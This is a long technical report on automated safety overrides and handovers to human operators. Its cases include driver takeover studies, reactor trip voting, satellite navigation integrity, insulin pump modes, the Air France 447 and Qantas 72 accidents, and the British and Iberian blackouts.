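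The request can also be for less than a full handover. In *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues studied requests for the driver only to monitor the car while it keeps driving. They compared monitoring by eye alone with monitoring with hands on the wheel. This milder request suits a weak alarm better than a full handover because the driver can start to follow the road before anyone knows whether the alarm is real.

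Another remedy is to state the system's confidence, for example as a 44% probability of ice. The accuracy of that number depends on the base rate the designers assume. Given the same measurements, the detector in the first example would report 50% if its designers assumed a dangerous change on 1 trip in 100, and 1% if they assumed 1 in 10,000. Even accurate information may not change behaviour. Dixon and colleagues told their participants which kind of error the aid would make. Those with the false-alarm-prone aid therefore had reason to trust it when it gave no alarm, but they kept checking the gauge.

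An alarm can also include a reason, such as "ice ahead" or "camera blocked". Lees and Lee's distinction suggests why this might help, since a reason can make a baffling false alarm understandable to the driver. The closest results in the meta-analysis are for directional requests, which indicate where the hazard is and had almost no effect on average takeover time. They might still improve the manoeuvre that follows, which takeover time doesn't measure, because a driver who knows that the hazard is on the right can steer left sooner.

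Simpler measures have clearer results. Adding sound or vibration to a purely visual request made takeovers 1.41 seconds faster. Drivers who had taken over once before were one second faster, and those not holding a device were 1.33 seconds faster. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld devices wherever an urgent takeover is possible. UNECE requires on-board displays to suspend any other activity as soon as the car issues a transition demand, but this requirement does not cover handheld phones.

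### Simulators and prepared participants

Only 5 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Simulator crashes are harmless, so participants may feel less pressure to respond quickly, and their takeover times may differ from those on the road. Zhang and colleagues think the direction of the effects is probably the same on the road, even if their size isn't. For example, using a handheld device should also delay a driver's takeover on a real motorway, though perhaps not by 1.33 seconds.

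It is harder to stop participants from expecting a takeover request. Gold and colleagues told participants that the automation was flawless and needed no monitoring until it issued a request. This encouraged them to stop watching the road, but they had practised with the request shortly before and knew they were in an experiment. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same participants went through several conditions, so many of them took over more than once. A driver on an ordinary commute may not have heard the request for months. Studies also rarely include people who are asleep or drunk.

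Experiments with small groups cannot measure the rate of rare failures. Even if all 28 drivers using automation in the BMW experiment had avoided the obstacle without trouble, the failure rate could still be as high as 10%. Crash investigations do include unprepared people, such as the crew of Air France flight 447 and the drivers in the BlueCruise crashes, but only a few at a time.

The low base rate of dangerous changes is perhaps the hardest condition to reproduce. If each drive lasts 15 minutes and a dangerous change occurs on 1 trip in 10,000, a simulator would have to run for 2,500 hours to produce one real alarm. Researchers therefore make danger far more common. In the gauge experiment, half the trials contained a failure. Such short experiments cannot show how a driver responds to the first real alarm after 14 years and a hundred false ones.

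## Records from reactors, satellite navigation and insulin pumps

Some automated systems have had overrides for decades, and their operators and regulators keep records. A nuclear reactor's protection system shuts the plant down automatically. Satellite navigation withdraws its guidance and leaves the approach to the pilots, and an insulin pump returns dosing to the wearer.

### Voting between reactor channels

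A reactor protection system compares measurements such as neutron flux, pressure, temperature and coolant flow with fixed limits. When a measurement crosses its limit, the system drives the control rods into the core and stops the chain reaction within seconds. Engineers call this a *trip* or a *scram*. A single faulty sensor could cause a needless trip or hide a real danger, so each quantity has several sensors with separate electronics. Each sensor and its electronics form a *channel*, and the reactor trips when enough channels show a measurement past the limit.

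Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of a false trip and a 1% chance of missing a real danger, and the channels fail independently. If either of two channels can trip the reactor, the chance of a false trip is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. The chance of a miss is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, because both channels have to fail. If both channels have to agree, the chance of a false trip is 0.01% and the chance of a miss is about 2%. If two out of three have to agree, either kind of error requires two wrong channels. There are three possible pairs, so the chance of each kind is about 0.03%.

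| Channels needed for a trip | False trips | Misses, independent channels | Misses, one in ten from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| One of two | 2% | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| Two of two | 0.01% | 2% | 1.9% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| Two of four | 0.06% | 0.0004% | 0.10% |

Many American plants use the last arrangement. *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Unavailability, 1984* (Eide, Calley and colleagues, 1999) describes reactors with three or four channels measuring each quantity, depending on the design. With four channels, three have to fail before the system misses a signal.

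The spare channel also makes testing easier. Technicians test each channel every three months and bypass it during the test, so a shutdown then requires two of the other three channels to trip. If they set the channel under test to "trip" instead, any one of the other three could shut the plant down, and the chance of a false trip would rise to about 3%.

### How a shared cause defeats voting

The calculation is valid only if the channels fail independently. A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several components from a single fault or event, such as a calibration mistake that a technician repeats on every channel. The last column of the table shows the miss rates if a tenth of each channel's misses come from a cause that disables all the channels at once. The rate for two out of four rises about 250-fold, from 0.0004% to 0.10%. The fourth channel then does almost nothing to reduce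 misses, because the shared cause alone accounts for 0.10%.

Real components also fail together more often than they would if they were independent. In the Westinghouse plants, a module that processes temperature signals failed to respond about 4.8 times in 1,000. If the modules were independent, three or more out of four would fail together about 4 times in 10 million. Eide and colleagues estimate 560 times in 10 million when they include shared causes, nearly 130 times as often. They estimate that the whole system fails about once in 45,000 demands, and that shared causes contribute 95% of that probability.

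For General Electric reactors, Eide, Beck and colleagues (1999), in *Reliability Study*, estimate a failure probability of 1 in 170,000, with an even higher share, over 99.9%, from common causes. Part of this comes from a 1984 event at one plant, involving the valves that release air so that water pressure can push each control rod in. The valve seats were made of an unsuitable material that tended to stick, which affected 183 of 187 valves to some degree. Better voting could not have helped, because these valves act after the vote.

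At Browns Ferry Unit 3 in 1980, operators scrammed the reactor by hand during a routine shutdown, and 76 of its 185 control rods failed to insert fully. The rod drives push out water as they move, and one of the two volumes that receive this water was already too full. In the model that Eide and colleagues used for later years, the protection system has failed if a third of the rods stay out, compared with 41% at Browns Ferry.

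Designers can reduce shared causes of failure by using different kinds of measurement. Most upsets in a Westinghouse plant set off at least three different trip signals, and a calibration error in the pressure channels leaves the temperature channels unaffected. Giving the operator a manual switch adds further protection. In the Westinghouse model, the switch cuts the failure probability by three-quarters, because the manual signal bypasses the electronic cards most likely to fail together. The reduction is only about half in the General Electric model, because the operator's signal still has to work through the same valves.

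### Reactor trip records

Johnson and Ma (2023), in *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, count 46 events with unplanned trips in 2020, 42 in 2021 and 41 in 2022. One trip can appear in two categories, so the number of trips may be slightly lower. With just over 90 reactors in operation, this is roughly one trip per reactor every two years. Trips used to be far more common, and at General Electric plants the rate fell by about 90% between 1984 and 1995.

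These totals include necessary trips. Idaho National Laboratory's *Rates of Initiating Events at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants 1988–2002* (2003) defines a *spurious reactor trip* as an automatic trip caused by a hardware failure or human error in the protection system. For example, a technician might vent an instrument line incorrectly, causing the sensor to send a signal that does not match the plant's condition.

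In their annual totals, Johnson and Ma group spurious trips with turbine trips, manual trips and other "general transients", which made up 34 of the 41 events in 2022, so the number of spurious trips that year was between 0 and 34. Even if all 34 were spurious, the average run length would be about two and a half years of operation per reactor, far longer than for the car detectors with a 1% or 2% error rate.

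The definition also excludes some false alarms. If a faulty signal stops the turbine, the reactor may then trip because its steam has nowhere to go. Idaho National Laboratory classes this as a turbine trip, since the turbine did stop. An engineer counting how often the plant shut down for no good reason would have to add such cases.

A reactor loses a lot of electricity output when it scrams. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, an unofficial tally, lists 779 scrams since 2011, of which operators started 315. Over the last five years, units took about 11 days on average to return to full power. That average probably includes long repairs, so a spurious scram with a quick diagnosis may lose much less output.

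After a trip stops the chain reaction, radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, so the plant still needs cooling. Seven of the 41 events in 2022 involved the loss of feedwater or of the condenser, both of which help remove this heat. Such a loss can cause a trip or follow one. A needless shutdown therefore carries some risk, because it relies on cooling equipment that may fail.

### Integrity and continuity in satellite navigation

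An aircraft can descend towards a runway using satellite signals if a second system checks them. These systems include WAAS in the United States, EGNOS in Europe and GAGAN in India. Ground stations at precisely known positions measure the errors in the satellite signals. The system then broadcasts corrections and bounds on the remaining errors.

Four quantities define what the system has to achieve.

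- The *alert limit* is the largest position error the aircraft may have without a warning.
- The *time to alert* is the longest permitted delay between the error passing that limit and the warning.
- *Integrity risk* is the probability that the error passes the limit and no warning arrives in time.
- *Continuity risk* is the probability that guidance disappears unexpectedly during the approach, given that it was working at the start.

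Integrity risk is thus the probability of a missed detection, where a detection counts only if it comes within a fixed time to alert. Continuity risk covers correct warnings and equipment failures as well as false alarms. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets the following values in Annex 10 to the Chicago Convention.

| | Approach with vertical guidance, type I | Category I precision approach |
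|---|---|---|
| Horizontal alert limit | 40 m | 40 m |
| Vertical alert limit | 50 m | 35 m to 10 m |
| Time to alert | 10 s | 6 s |
| Integrity risk | 2 in 10 million per approach | 2 in 10 million per approach |
| Continuity risk | 8 in a million per 15 s | 8 in a million per 15 s |

For a 150-second approach, the standard permits a risk of losing guidance (continuity risk) of 8 in 100,000, or 1 in 12,500. This is 400 times the permitted risk of an undetected dangerous error (integrity risk), which is 1 in 5 million. The difference makes sense because pilots who lose guidance can usually climb away and try again, but pilots following wrong guidance may fly into the ground.

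The receiver cannot measure its position error in flight, so it calculates a *protection level*, a bound that the error should almost never exceed. For vertical guidance it multiplies the estimated standard deviation of the error by 5.33. A normally distributed error exceeds 5.33 standard deviations about once in 10 million. If the standard deviation is 3 m, the protection level is 16 m, well under the 50 m limit. If a disturbance in the upper atmosphere raises the standard deviation to 10 m, the protection level becomes 53 m and the receiver withdraws the guidance.

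WAAS withdraws guidance when it can no longer rule out a large position error, which happens much more often than an actual large error. The aircraft's real error may still be tiny then. According to Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia, WAAS positions are typically accurate to within 1 m sideways and 1.5 m vertically over most of the contiguous United States. The designers accepted interruptions in guidance to keep the integrity risk low.

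The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats its standard vertical guidance as available when the horizontal protection level is below 40 m and the vertical one below 50 m. Coordinates' *GNSS SBAS constellation specific monthly analysis summary April 2026* (2026) plots the protection levels of India's GAGAN system for a single disturbed day. The horizontal level, usually 10 to 30 m, rose to nearly 75 m, and the vertical level peaked near 200 m. The main disturbance lasted around 50 minutes. By the FAA's criterion, no aircraft there could have used vertical guidance at the peak.

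Such an outage affects continuity only for aircraft already on the approach. For a crew that has not started, it counts against *availability*, the share of time in which the service can be used. That crew can choose another kind of approach or another airport. EGNOS's *Monthly Performance Report* (2026) covers availability, continuity risk and integrity in separate sections, so readers can see frequent outages even when the integrity record is good.

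The corrections and the information behind the protection level can also fail from a shared cause, because the same broadcast carries both. Inside GNSS's *What Simple Measures Can Be Taken to Limit the Potential Impact* warns that an attacker who forges these messages can create large, unbounded position errors without overpowering any existing signal. A forged message could shift the position and also indicate that nothing is wrong. The factor of 5.33 doesn't protect against this, because it assumes that the estimated standard deviation is correct.

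### Exits from automatic mode in insulin pumps

People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin. Too little lets blood glucose rise, and too much can lower it until the person loses consciousness. A *hybrid closed-loop* pump reads a glucose sensor under the skin and automatically adjusts the background flow of insulin, but the user still has to program mealtime doses. *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* names Medtronic's MiniMed 670G as the first such pump on the market.

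In Auto Mode, the 670G adjusts the background insulin every five minutes. *Current Diabetes Technology* explains that users must calibrate the sensor with a finger-prick test every 12 hours and whenever the pump prompts them. The pump leaves Auto Mode if a calibration is overdue, if it loses the sensor signal, or if it has been delivering insulin at its highest or lowest permitted rate for too long. The last condition can reveal a kinked tube that blocks some of the insulin, because the controller keeps commanding more.

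After the pump exits automated mode, it delivers background insulin at a preset rate and the user decides on any changes. This combines escalation with a very simple fallback controller. One automatic protection can stay on in manual mode. It stops the insulin when the pump predicts that glucose will soon fall to a preset low value. Glucose usually changes over tens of minutes, so the user has far more time than a driver on ice, but may be asleep when the alarm sounds.

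Clinical studies of these pumps generally report the share of time in automatic mode, not the number of exits. In *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children*, 105 children aged 7 to 13 used the 670G at home for three months, with Auto Mode on for a median of 81% of the time. A child at the median spent about four and a half hours a day outside it. That could be one long exit or a dozen short ones, which matters to a parent who has to get up for each.

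Use can also decline as the novelty wears off. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* followed 71 children who started hybrid closed-loop treatment.

| Time since starting | Sensor in use | Automatic mode on |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 85% | 78% |
| 3 months | 83% | 69% |
| 6 months | 79% | 63% |

Use of automatic mode fell by 15 percentage points between four weeks and six months, but sensor use fell by only 6. Missing sensors therefore probably explain less than half of the decline. The rest could have happened because the pump forced exits from the mode, or because children and parents got tired of its demands and switched it off. Six of the 71 children gave up automatic mode within six months and four more stopped using the system later, 14% in total.

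Better preparation may help people keep using the system. In *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system*, people moved from injections to the 670G through a planned ten-day course, and nobody dropped out in the following three months. Median sensor use was 92%. But only three of the 71 Australian children had stopped by three months, so the difference is small, and the follow-up was too short to cover the period when more of the Australians stopped.

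A person who leaves automatic mode loses its benefits, which are moderate. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that in the 670G's main trial, the share of time spent in the target glucose range rose from 69% to 74% for adults and from 60% to 67% for adolescents. The trial compared the same people before and after, without a control group, so extra attention from the researchers may account for some of the gain.

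### What later pumps changed

Medtronic's next pump, the 770G, kept the 670G's control algorithm, according to *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*. The 780G then let users adjust the target glucose and added automatic correction doses. The FLAIR trial compared this newer system with the 670G in adolescents and young adults. The newer system kept glucose in the target range for longer and gave fewer alerts, while time with low glucose was similar.

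A higher alarm threshold alone would probably not have achieved this. A controller that keeps glucose steadier also triggers fewer alarms. But the trial changed several features at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Other manufacturers removed a different cause of exits from automatic mode, missed finger pricks. Tandem's Control-IQ pump works with a factory-calibrated sensor that doesn't need routine finger pricks.

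### Why misses are harder to count

A false trip at a reactor stops the plant, and the owner has to report it. If a protection system loses the ability to trip and nobody notices, there is no event to report until a trip is needed. Missed trips therefore appear in the records only when such a failure coincides with a real danger, and both are rare.

The General Electric reactors had 1,277 unplanned trips from 1984 to 1995, and their protection systems worked every time. Eide and colleagues calculate that this record alone could not rule out a failure rate as high as 1 in 670 trips. Their own estimate, 1 in 170,000, is about 250 times lower. If that estimate is right, it would take around 1,600 years on average to see one failure at the trip rate of those years. Safer operation makes the wait longer because it reduces the number of trips.

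Eide and colleagues could not tell which signals each trip should have produced, so a channel may have failed unnoticed even when a trip succeeded, because the other channels were enough to trigger it.

Their low figure therefore comes from a model that combines the failure rates of individual parts. This model uses far more data, because technicians test the parts regularly, but its result depends on how often the analysts assume that parts fail together. In the Westinghouse model, almost half of the failure probability comes from two electronic cards failing at once. The analysts counted no such events. They excluded a 1989 case in which maintenance work disabled both cards at one plant, because the reactor was shut down and staff found the fault before restarting it.

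Estimates based on whole-system failures varied even more. A 1976 study counted no failures in 110,000 trips, most of them on naval reactors, and estimated 7 in 10 million. Two years later, a government study counted one failure in about 700 reactor-years and estimated 1 in 9,000, more than 150 times as high. Such estimates can depend mostly on a single event and on whether it is included.

Newer equipment has an even shorter record. Liu, Ma and Lane report that the reliability of digital reactor controls is hard to quantify, partly because operating experience is limited and analysts classify failures inconsistently.

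Evidence is easier to collect for satellite navigation, because the true location of a receiver at a surveyed point on the ground is known. An analyst can compare the actual error with the protection level every second and count how often the error is larger, without waiting for an aircraft to be in danger. Even so, showing with 95% confidence that the integrity risk is below 2 in 10 million takes about 15 million approaches in which the error never exceeds the protection level. At 150 seconds each, that is 71 years of data from one receiver. Forty receivers could collect it in under two years if their errors were independent, but a single atmospheric disturbance can affect many of them at once.

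Insulin pump trials are much too small to establish the rate of rare events such as severe low glucose. The main 670G trial and the trial in younger children together followed 229 people for three months each, or 57 person-years, and recorded no episodes. The true rate could still be as high as one episode per 19 person-years. The pump's log is a poor substitute for a larger trial because it depends on the same sensor as the controller. In the children's trial, about 15% of sensor readings differed from blood tests by more than 20 mg/dL or 20%. If the sensor reads high and the pump gives too much insulin, the log may show normal glucose throughout.

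The usual remedy is to look for misses before they matter. General Electric plants have to test a tenth of their control rods every four months, and Eide and colleagues believe this helped staff find the sticking valves before too many failed. Regulators also study near-accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists serious events with an estimate of how likely each was to end in damage to the reactor core. These estimates cover events in which some protection failed and the rest held, but they again depend on a model of what else might have gone wrong.

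## Investigations of aircraft and power-grid failures

An accident investigation can follow a single override from the first measurement to the outcome. Counts of reactor trips or pump exits rarely allow this, because most record only that an override happened. With enough recorded data, investigators can check separately whether the detector raised an alarm in time, whether its trigger rule interpreted the measurements correctly, whether the override suited the situation, and whether the person or controller who received the decision could handle it. Two well-documented cases involve the Airbus A330 and two involve power grids.

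### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation authority BEA, reconstructs the flight from recorders that search teams recovered from the seabed almost two years later.

An A330 calculates its airspeed from air pressure, which it measures partly with three heated tubes called Pitot probes. Each probe supplies a separate system, so the aircraft has three independent speeds. The computers that run the autopilot disconnect it if fewer than two of these speeds are valid. The flight-control computers normally use the middle of the three speeds. If one speed differs too much from the other two, they drop it and average the remaining pair. If that pair also disagrees, they reject both. They also respond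 if the speed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second.

When the computers reject the speeds, they also switch to a different *control law*, the rule that turns movements of the pilot's stick into movements of the control surfaces. In normal law, the computers limit the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when this angle becomes too large. On this flight, the computers switched to a law called alternate 2, which has no such limit, and the pilots get only a warning that a stall is near.

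Having three probes protects the aircraft well against one faulty probe, but ice crystals can block all three at once, just as a shared cause can disable several reactor channels. The BEA considers such a blockage the likely start of the accident. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet, the captain had gone to rest, and two copilots were at the controls.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, then the automatic thrust. One copilot says "I have the controls" and pulls the nose up. The speed on the left display drops from about 275 to 60 knots. |
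| 2:10:16 | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds. The nose rises to 11° in ten seconds. |
| 2:10:36 | The left display is correct again after 29 seconds. It shows 223 knots. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The copilot selects maximum thrust and pulls the nose up. |
| About 2:11:06 | All three displayed speeds agree, at 185 knots. |
| About 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute with an angle of attack above 40°. |
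| 2:14:28 | The recordings end at the sea surface. |

The detector and its trigger rule worked, since the speeds really were wrong and the computers disconnected the autopilot promptly. The failure came after control passed to the crew. The copilot took over at once, faster than most drivers in the takeover experiments, but his first inputs destabilised the flight path. Both copilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous training season, but BEA found that the crew never connected the lost speeds with the procedure for that situation and never recognised the stall.

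The override also made the crew's task harder by removing the stall protection just as it gave them control. Then the stall warning became misleading. It needs a valid angle of attack, and when the recorded speeds became invalid at about 2:11:42, the warning stopped after sounding for 54 seconds, although the aircraft was deep in the stall. About half a minute later the copilot pushed the nose down, which was the right direction. The angle of attack fell, the speeds became valid, and the warning started again. A pilot who trusted the warning could have concluded that pushing the nose down was causing the stall.

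### Whether the autopilot should have stayed on

The aircraft would probably not have been safer if the autopilot that was flying it had stayed in control. BEA gives the example of an A330 at 35,000 feet and Mach 0.8 whose blocked probes make the indicated Mach number drop to 0.3. The indicated airspeed then falls from 272 to 97 knots, and the indicated altitude drops by about 300 feet. An automatic thrust system set to hold 272 knots would add thrust, and an autopilot set to hold 35,000 feet would climb, even though the aircraft had lost neither speed nor altitude. Together they could push the aircraft beyond its speed limit while the displays showed it flying far too slowly.

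The claim is more plausible for a fallback controller that doesn't use airspeed. Before the disconnection, the aircraft was cruising steadily with its nose about 2.5° up. Its inertial units measure attitude without the Pitot probes, so a simple controller could have held the nose and wings in position and left the thrust alone. When the automatic thrust disconnects by itself, the A330 already locks the engines at their current thrust until the crew intervenes, which this crew did within 20 seconds. The fallback would have been needed for about a minute, until all three displayed speeds agreed. BEA says such blockages generally last one or two minutes.

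That controller would also have a recoverable set. Holding attitude and thrust suits an aircraft that was at a safe speed a moment earlier. If the aircraft were actually slowing down, because of a failing engine, for example, holding them could let it slow further until it stalled. The fallback would therefore need evidence that the measured speed had changed but the actual speed had not. A drop of more than 200 knots in measured speed within seconds is good evidence of this, because an airliner in cruise can't decelerate that fast. A slow blockage of the probes would be harder to identify.

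The crew could have achieved much the same with small inputs. In alternate law, moving the stick fore and aft still commands a load factor, so a centred stick commands roughly steady flight. Roll needed more attention, because the stick moved the ailerons directly and the aircraft had begun to bank. The accident shows that an override can leave people with less protection than they had before, and that about a minute with a correct airspeed display may not be enough for them to regain control. Because small inputs could have worked, it doesn't show that people are generally the wrong recipients of control.

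### Qantas 72

Eight months before the Air France accident, another A330 dived because its computers did act on a wrong measurement. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008. One of its three air data inertial reference units, which supply flight measurements to the other computers, started sending brief wrong values, or *spikes*. Two minutes later, the flight-control computers responded to spikes in the angle of attack by pitching the nose down.

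The manoeuvre injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers. The command lasted less than two seconds, but FlightGlobal reports that it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. A second, milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later.

Pitching down is a sensible response to a real stall risk because it reduces the angle of attack. Here, a false alarm triggered this override, and the pilots had done nothing to cause it. Air France 447 lost a similar protection when its control law changed. If designers make such protections switch off more easily, fewer false alarms will cause a dive, but more crews will lack protection when they need it.

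The designers had expected occasional spikes and included an algorithm to reject them. flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*, a blog post, quotes the ATSB's finding that the algorithm was generally very effective but could not handle several spikes from one unit 1.2 seconds apart. One would expect that timing to defeat a filter with a fixed *hold time*, which responds to a jump in the readings by using the last good value until the hold time ends, then returns to live readings.

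Suppose the hold time is 1.2 seconds, the true angle of attack is 2°, and the faulty unit sends spikes of 50° lasting 0.1 seconds each. When a spike arrives, the filter outputs 2° for the next 1.2 seconds.

- If the next spike comes at 0.6 seconds, it has no effect, because the filter is still holding the old value.
- If it comes at 2 seconds, the filter has returned to live readings, registers a new jump and holds again.
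- If it comes at 1.2 seconds, the filter returns to live readings during the spike and passes on 50° as if it were normal.

This weakness can stay hidden for a long time because a unit that sends a single spike will never expose it. If spikes occupied a random 1% of the time, each hold would have a 1% chance of ending during one. At most 100 such holds fit into two minutes, and the chance that at least one of those 100 ends during a spike is 63%. The filter would therefore pass a test with isolated spikes, even though a persistently faulty unit would probably defeat it within minutes.

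The A330's computers take the middle of three airspeed readings, which removes a spike from one unit whenever it occurs. But this fails when ice blocks two probes in the same way. A hold time can bridge a short disturbance that affects all the sensors, as long as good values return before it ends. Designers could combine the two methods, but they would also need to decide what happens if the readings still disagree when the hold ends.

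The manufacturer redesigned the algorithm after the accident. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* reports that investigators never established why the unit sent the spikes, only that a rare internal or external event probably set them off. Engineers could still repair the trigger rule, because it should have tolerated such spikes whatever their cause.

### The British power cut of 9 August 2019

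Small generators connected to a local network have relays that disconnect them if that network becomes an *island*, separated from the main grid. A generator that keeps feeding an island can electrify lines that repair crews expect to be dead. The switch that created the island may be many kilometres away, so the relay has to infer the separation from the local voltage. Slides by NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, describe two ways to do this.

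A *rate-of-change-of-frequency* relay measures how fast the grid frequency, normally 50 Hz, is rising or falling. The frequency follows the speed of the large rotating machines in power stations. If supply falls short of demand, these machines give up some of their stored energy and slow down. The initial rate of change is approximately

rate = 50 × imbalance / (2 × stored energy)

with the rate in hertz per second, the imbalance in megawatts and the stored energy in megajoules. A large grid stores a great deal of energy, so its frequency changes slowly, while a small island's frequency can change quickly. The relay therefore treats a fast change as evidence of an island.

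A *vector-shift* relay detects a sudden jump in the timing of the voltage wave. With a threshold of 6°, it trips when the wave arrives a third of a millisecond early or late. Separation from the grid causes such a jump because the generator's current abruptly takes a different path.

Vector shifts and rapid frequency changes can also occur when no island has formed. Networks' *What can we learn from August 9th?* notes that engineers already knew that a short circuit can trigger vector-shift relays and that a large enough loss of generation can trigger rate-of-change relays. Both happened within seconds on 9 August 2019.

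At 16:52 lightning struck a transmission line. The line's protection cleared the short circuit in about a tenth of a second and reconnected the line 20 seconds later, as designed. Bialek (2019) lists the generation lost.

| Cause | Generation lost |
|---|---|
| Vector-shift relays on small generators | 150 MW |
| Hornsea wind farm, with incorrect turbine control settings | 737 MW |
| Steam turbine at Little Barford, with disagreeing speed signals | 244 MW |
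| Rate-of-change relays on small generators, after the losses above | 350 MW |
| Total | 1,481 MW |

On 9 August 2019, National Grid ESO, then Great Britain's grid operator, was holding 1,000 MW of automatic reserve, enough to cover the largest single loss the rules required it to consider. The frequency fell to 48.9 Hz or lower, according to AFRY's consultancy report *GB load loss on 9 August 2019*, and another protection system cut off about 5% of demand to stop the fall. More than a million consumers lost power, according to a review by Transpower, New Zealand's grid operator.

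The small generators were still connected to the main grid when their relays tripped, so the trips were false alarms. The relays measured the disturbance correctly, but their trigger rule misclassified it as islanding. These trips accounted for about 500 MW, a third of the total loss. Without them, the loss would have been 981 MW, just within the reserve.

The relays may not have caused the power cut. National Grid ESO (2020) gives the total loss at the two large plants as 1,378 MW, more than the steam turbine and the wind farm lost in the sequence above, so the reserve might have been too small anyway. The relay figures are also estimates, because local network companies had little detailed monitoring of small generators.

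Some of the false trips may have caused others. By the formula, a loss of 1,131 MW changes the frequency fast enough to reach the relays' threshold of 0.125 Hz/s if the grid stores less than about 226,000 megajoules. Without the 150 MW that the vector-shift relays disconnected, the loss would have reached the threshold only if the grid stored less than about 196,000 megajoules. If the stored energy was between these values, the vector-shift trips were enough to set off the rate-of-change relays. The real sequence took several seconds, so this simple calculation can't show whether they did.

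### A higher threshold and its cost

A programme to change the relays was already under way. *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system* (MacIver, 2021) gives the new rate-of-change setting as 1 Hz/s, or 0.5 Hz/s for thermal generators, up from 0.125 Hz/s. The government-published review *GB POWER SYSTEM* (2019) called for a review of the programme's timetable.

On a grid that stores 200,000 megajoules, a loss of 1,000 MW reaches the old threshold. Reaching 1 Hz/s would take a loss of 8,000 MW, so ordinary disturbances should no longer trip these relays. The change also gives more freedom to the operator, who previously had to keep the grid's frequency from changing faster than the most sensitive relays allowed.

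This also makes the relay less sensitive to real islands. For a 10 MW generator that stores 30 megajoules and suddenly has to supply an island alone, the table shows the smallest mismatch between its output and local demand that would trip the relay.

| Setting | Smallest mismatch detected |
|---|---|
| 0.125 Hz/s | 0.15 MW |
| 0.5 Hz/s | 0.6 MW |
| 1 Hz/s | 1.2 MW |

With a mismatch of 1 MW, the frequency changes at 0.83 Hz/s, so the old setting detects the island and the highest new one does not. If nothing corrects the mismatch, the frequency will be 2 Hz from normal after two and a half seconds, and a relay with a simple frequency limit could then disconnect the generator. In that case, the new setting delays detection by a few seconds. No setting in the table detects an island whose supply and demand differ by only 0.1 MW, but such a close match should be rare.

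### Why protective trips come together

A relay's average run length is the same whether relays fail separately or together. Suppose a grid has 100 generators of 10 MW each, and each relay gives one false alarm a year. If the false alarms come at random times, the grid loses 10 MW about twice a week, with little effect. If the same disturbance triggers all of them, it loses 1,000 MW at once.

A rule that requires enough reserve for the largest single loss doesn't cover generators that share a relay setting, because they can all disconnect at once. NESO's slides list 1,500 MW at risk from rate-of-change relays and 1,200 MW from vector-shift relays. Either amount alone would have exceeded the reserve of August 2019.

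Engineers could give the relays different thresholds so that they don't all trip together. This helps only if something restores the frequency or voltage before the next relay reaches its limit. If each disconnection makes the disturbance worse, different thresholds may spread the same collapse over several seconds.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

That feedback was central to the 2025 blackout that cut power to continental Spain and Portugal and affected more than 50 million people. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, summarises the investigation by a 49-member expert panel. Two experts from countries that the blackout did not affect led the panel.

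The grid failed because its voltage rose too high. Generators can lower the voltage by absorbing *reactive power*, which flows back and forth in each cycle without delivering net energy. Spanish solar and wind plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Suppose a plant produces 100 MW and absorbs 20 units of reactive power. If its output halves, it absorbs only 10 units, and the voltage rises. If it disconnects because the voltage is too high, it absorbs nothing, and the voltage rises further for the plants still connected.

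Two periods of oscillation in the half hour before the collapse created the conditions for it. Operators in Spain and France stopped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised the voltage. The sequence below combines the expert panel's press slides (ENTSO-E, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal*, 2026) with Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026).

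| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises. Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and some small ones reduce output or disconnect. |
| 12:32:57 | Overvoltage protection trips a transformer near Granada, disconnecting 355 MW. |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar plants disconnect near Badajoz. |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW of solar and wind plants disconnect in several regions. |
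| 12:33:19 | The frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect. |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the grid has collapsed. |

Overvoltage relays protect equipment, and the voltage in Spain really was high. It stayed above 1.1 times the nominal value (above 440 kV on the 400 kV network) for 16 seconds, according to an extract from the final report in gruizlegal's *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). This overvoltage helped to bring down two national grids, but it did not count as a voltage violation on the European incident classification scale, which requires at least 30 seconds.

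### Early and permitted disconnections

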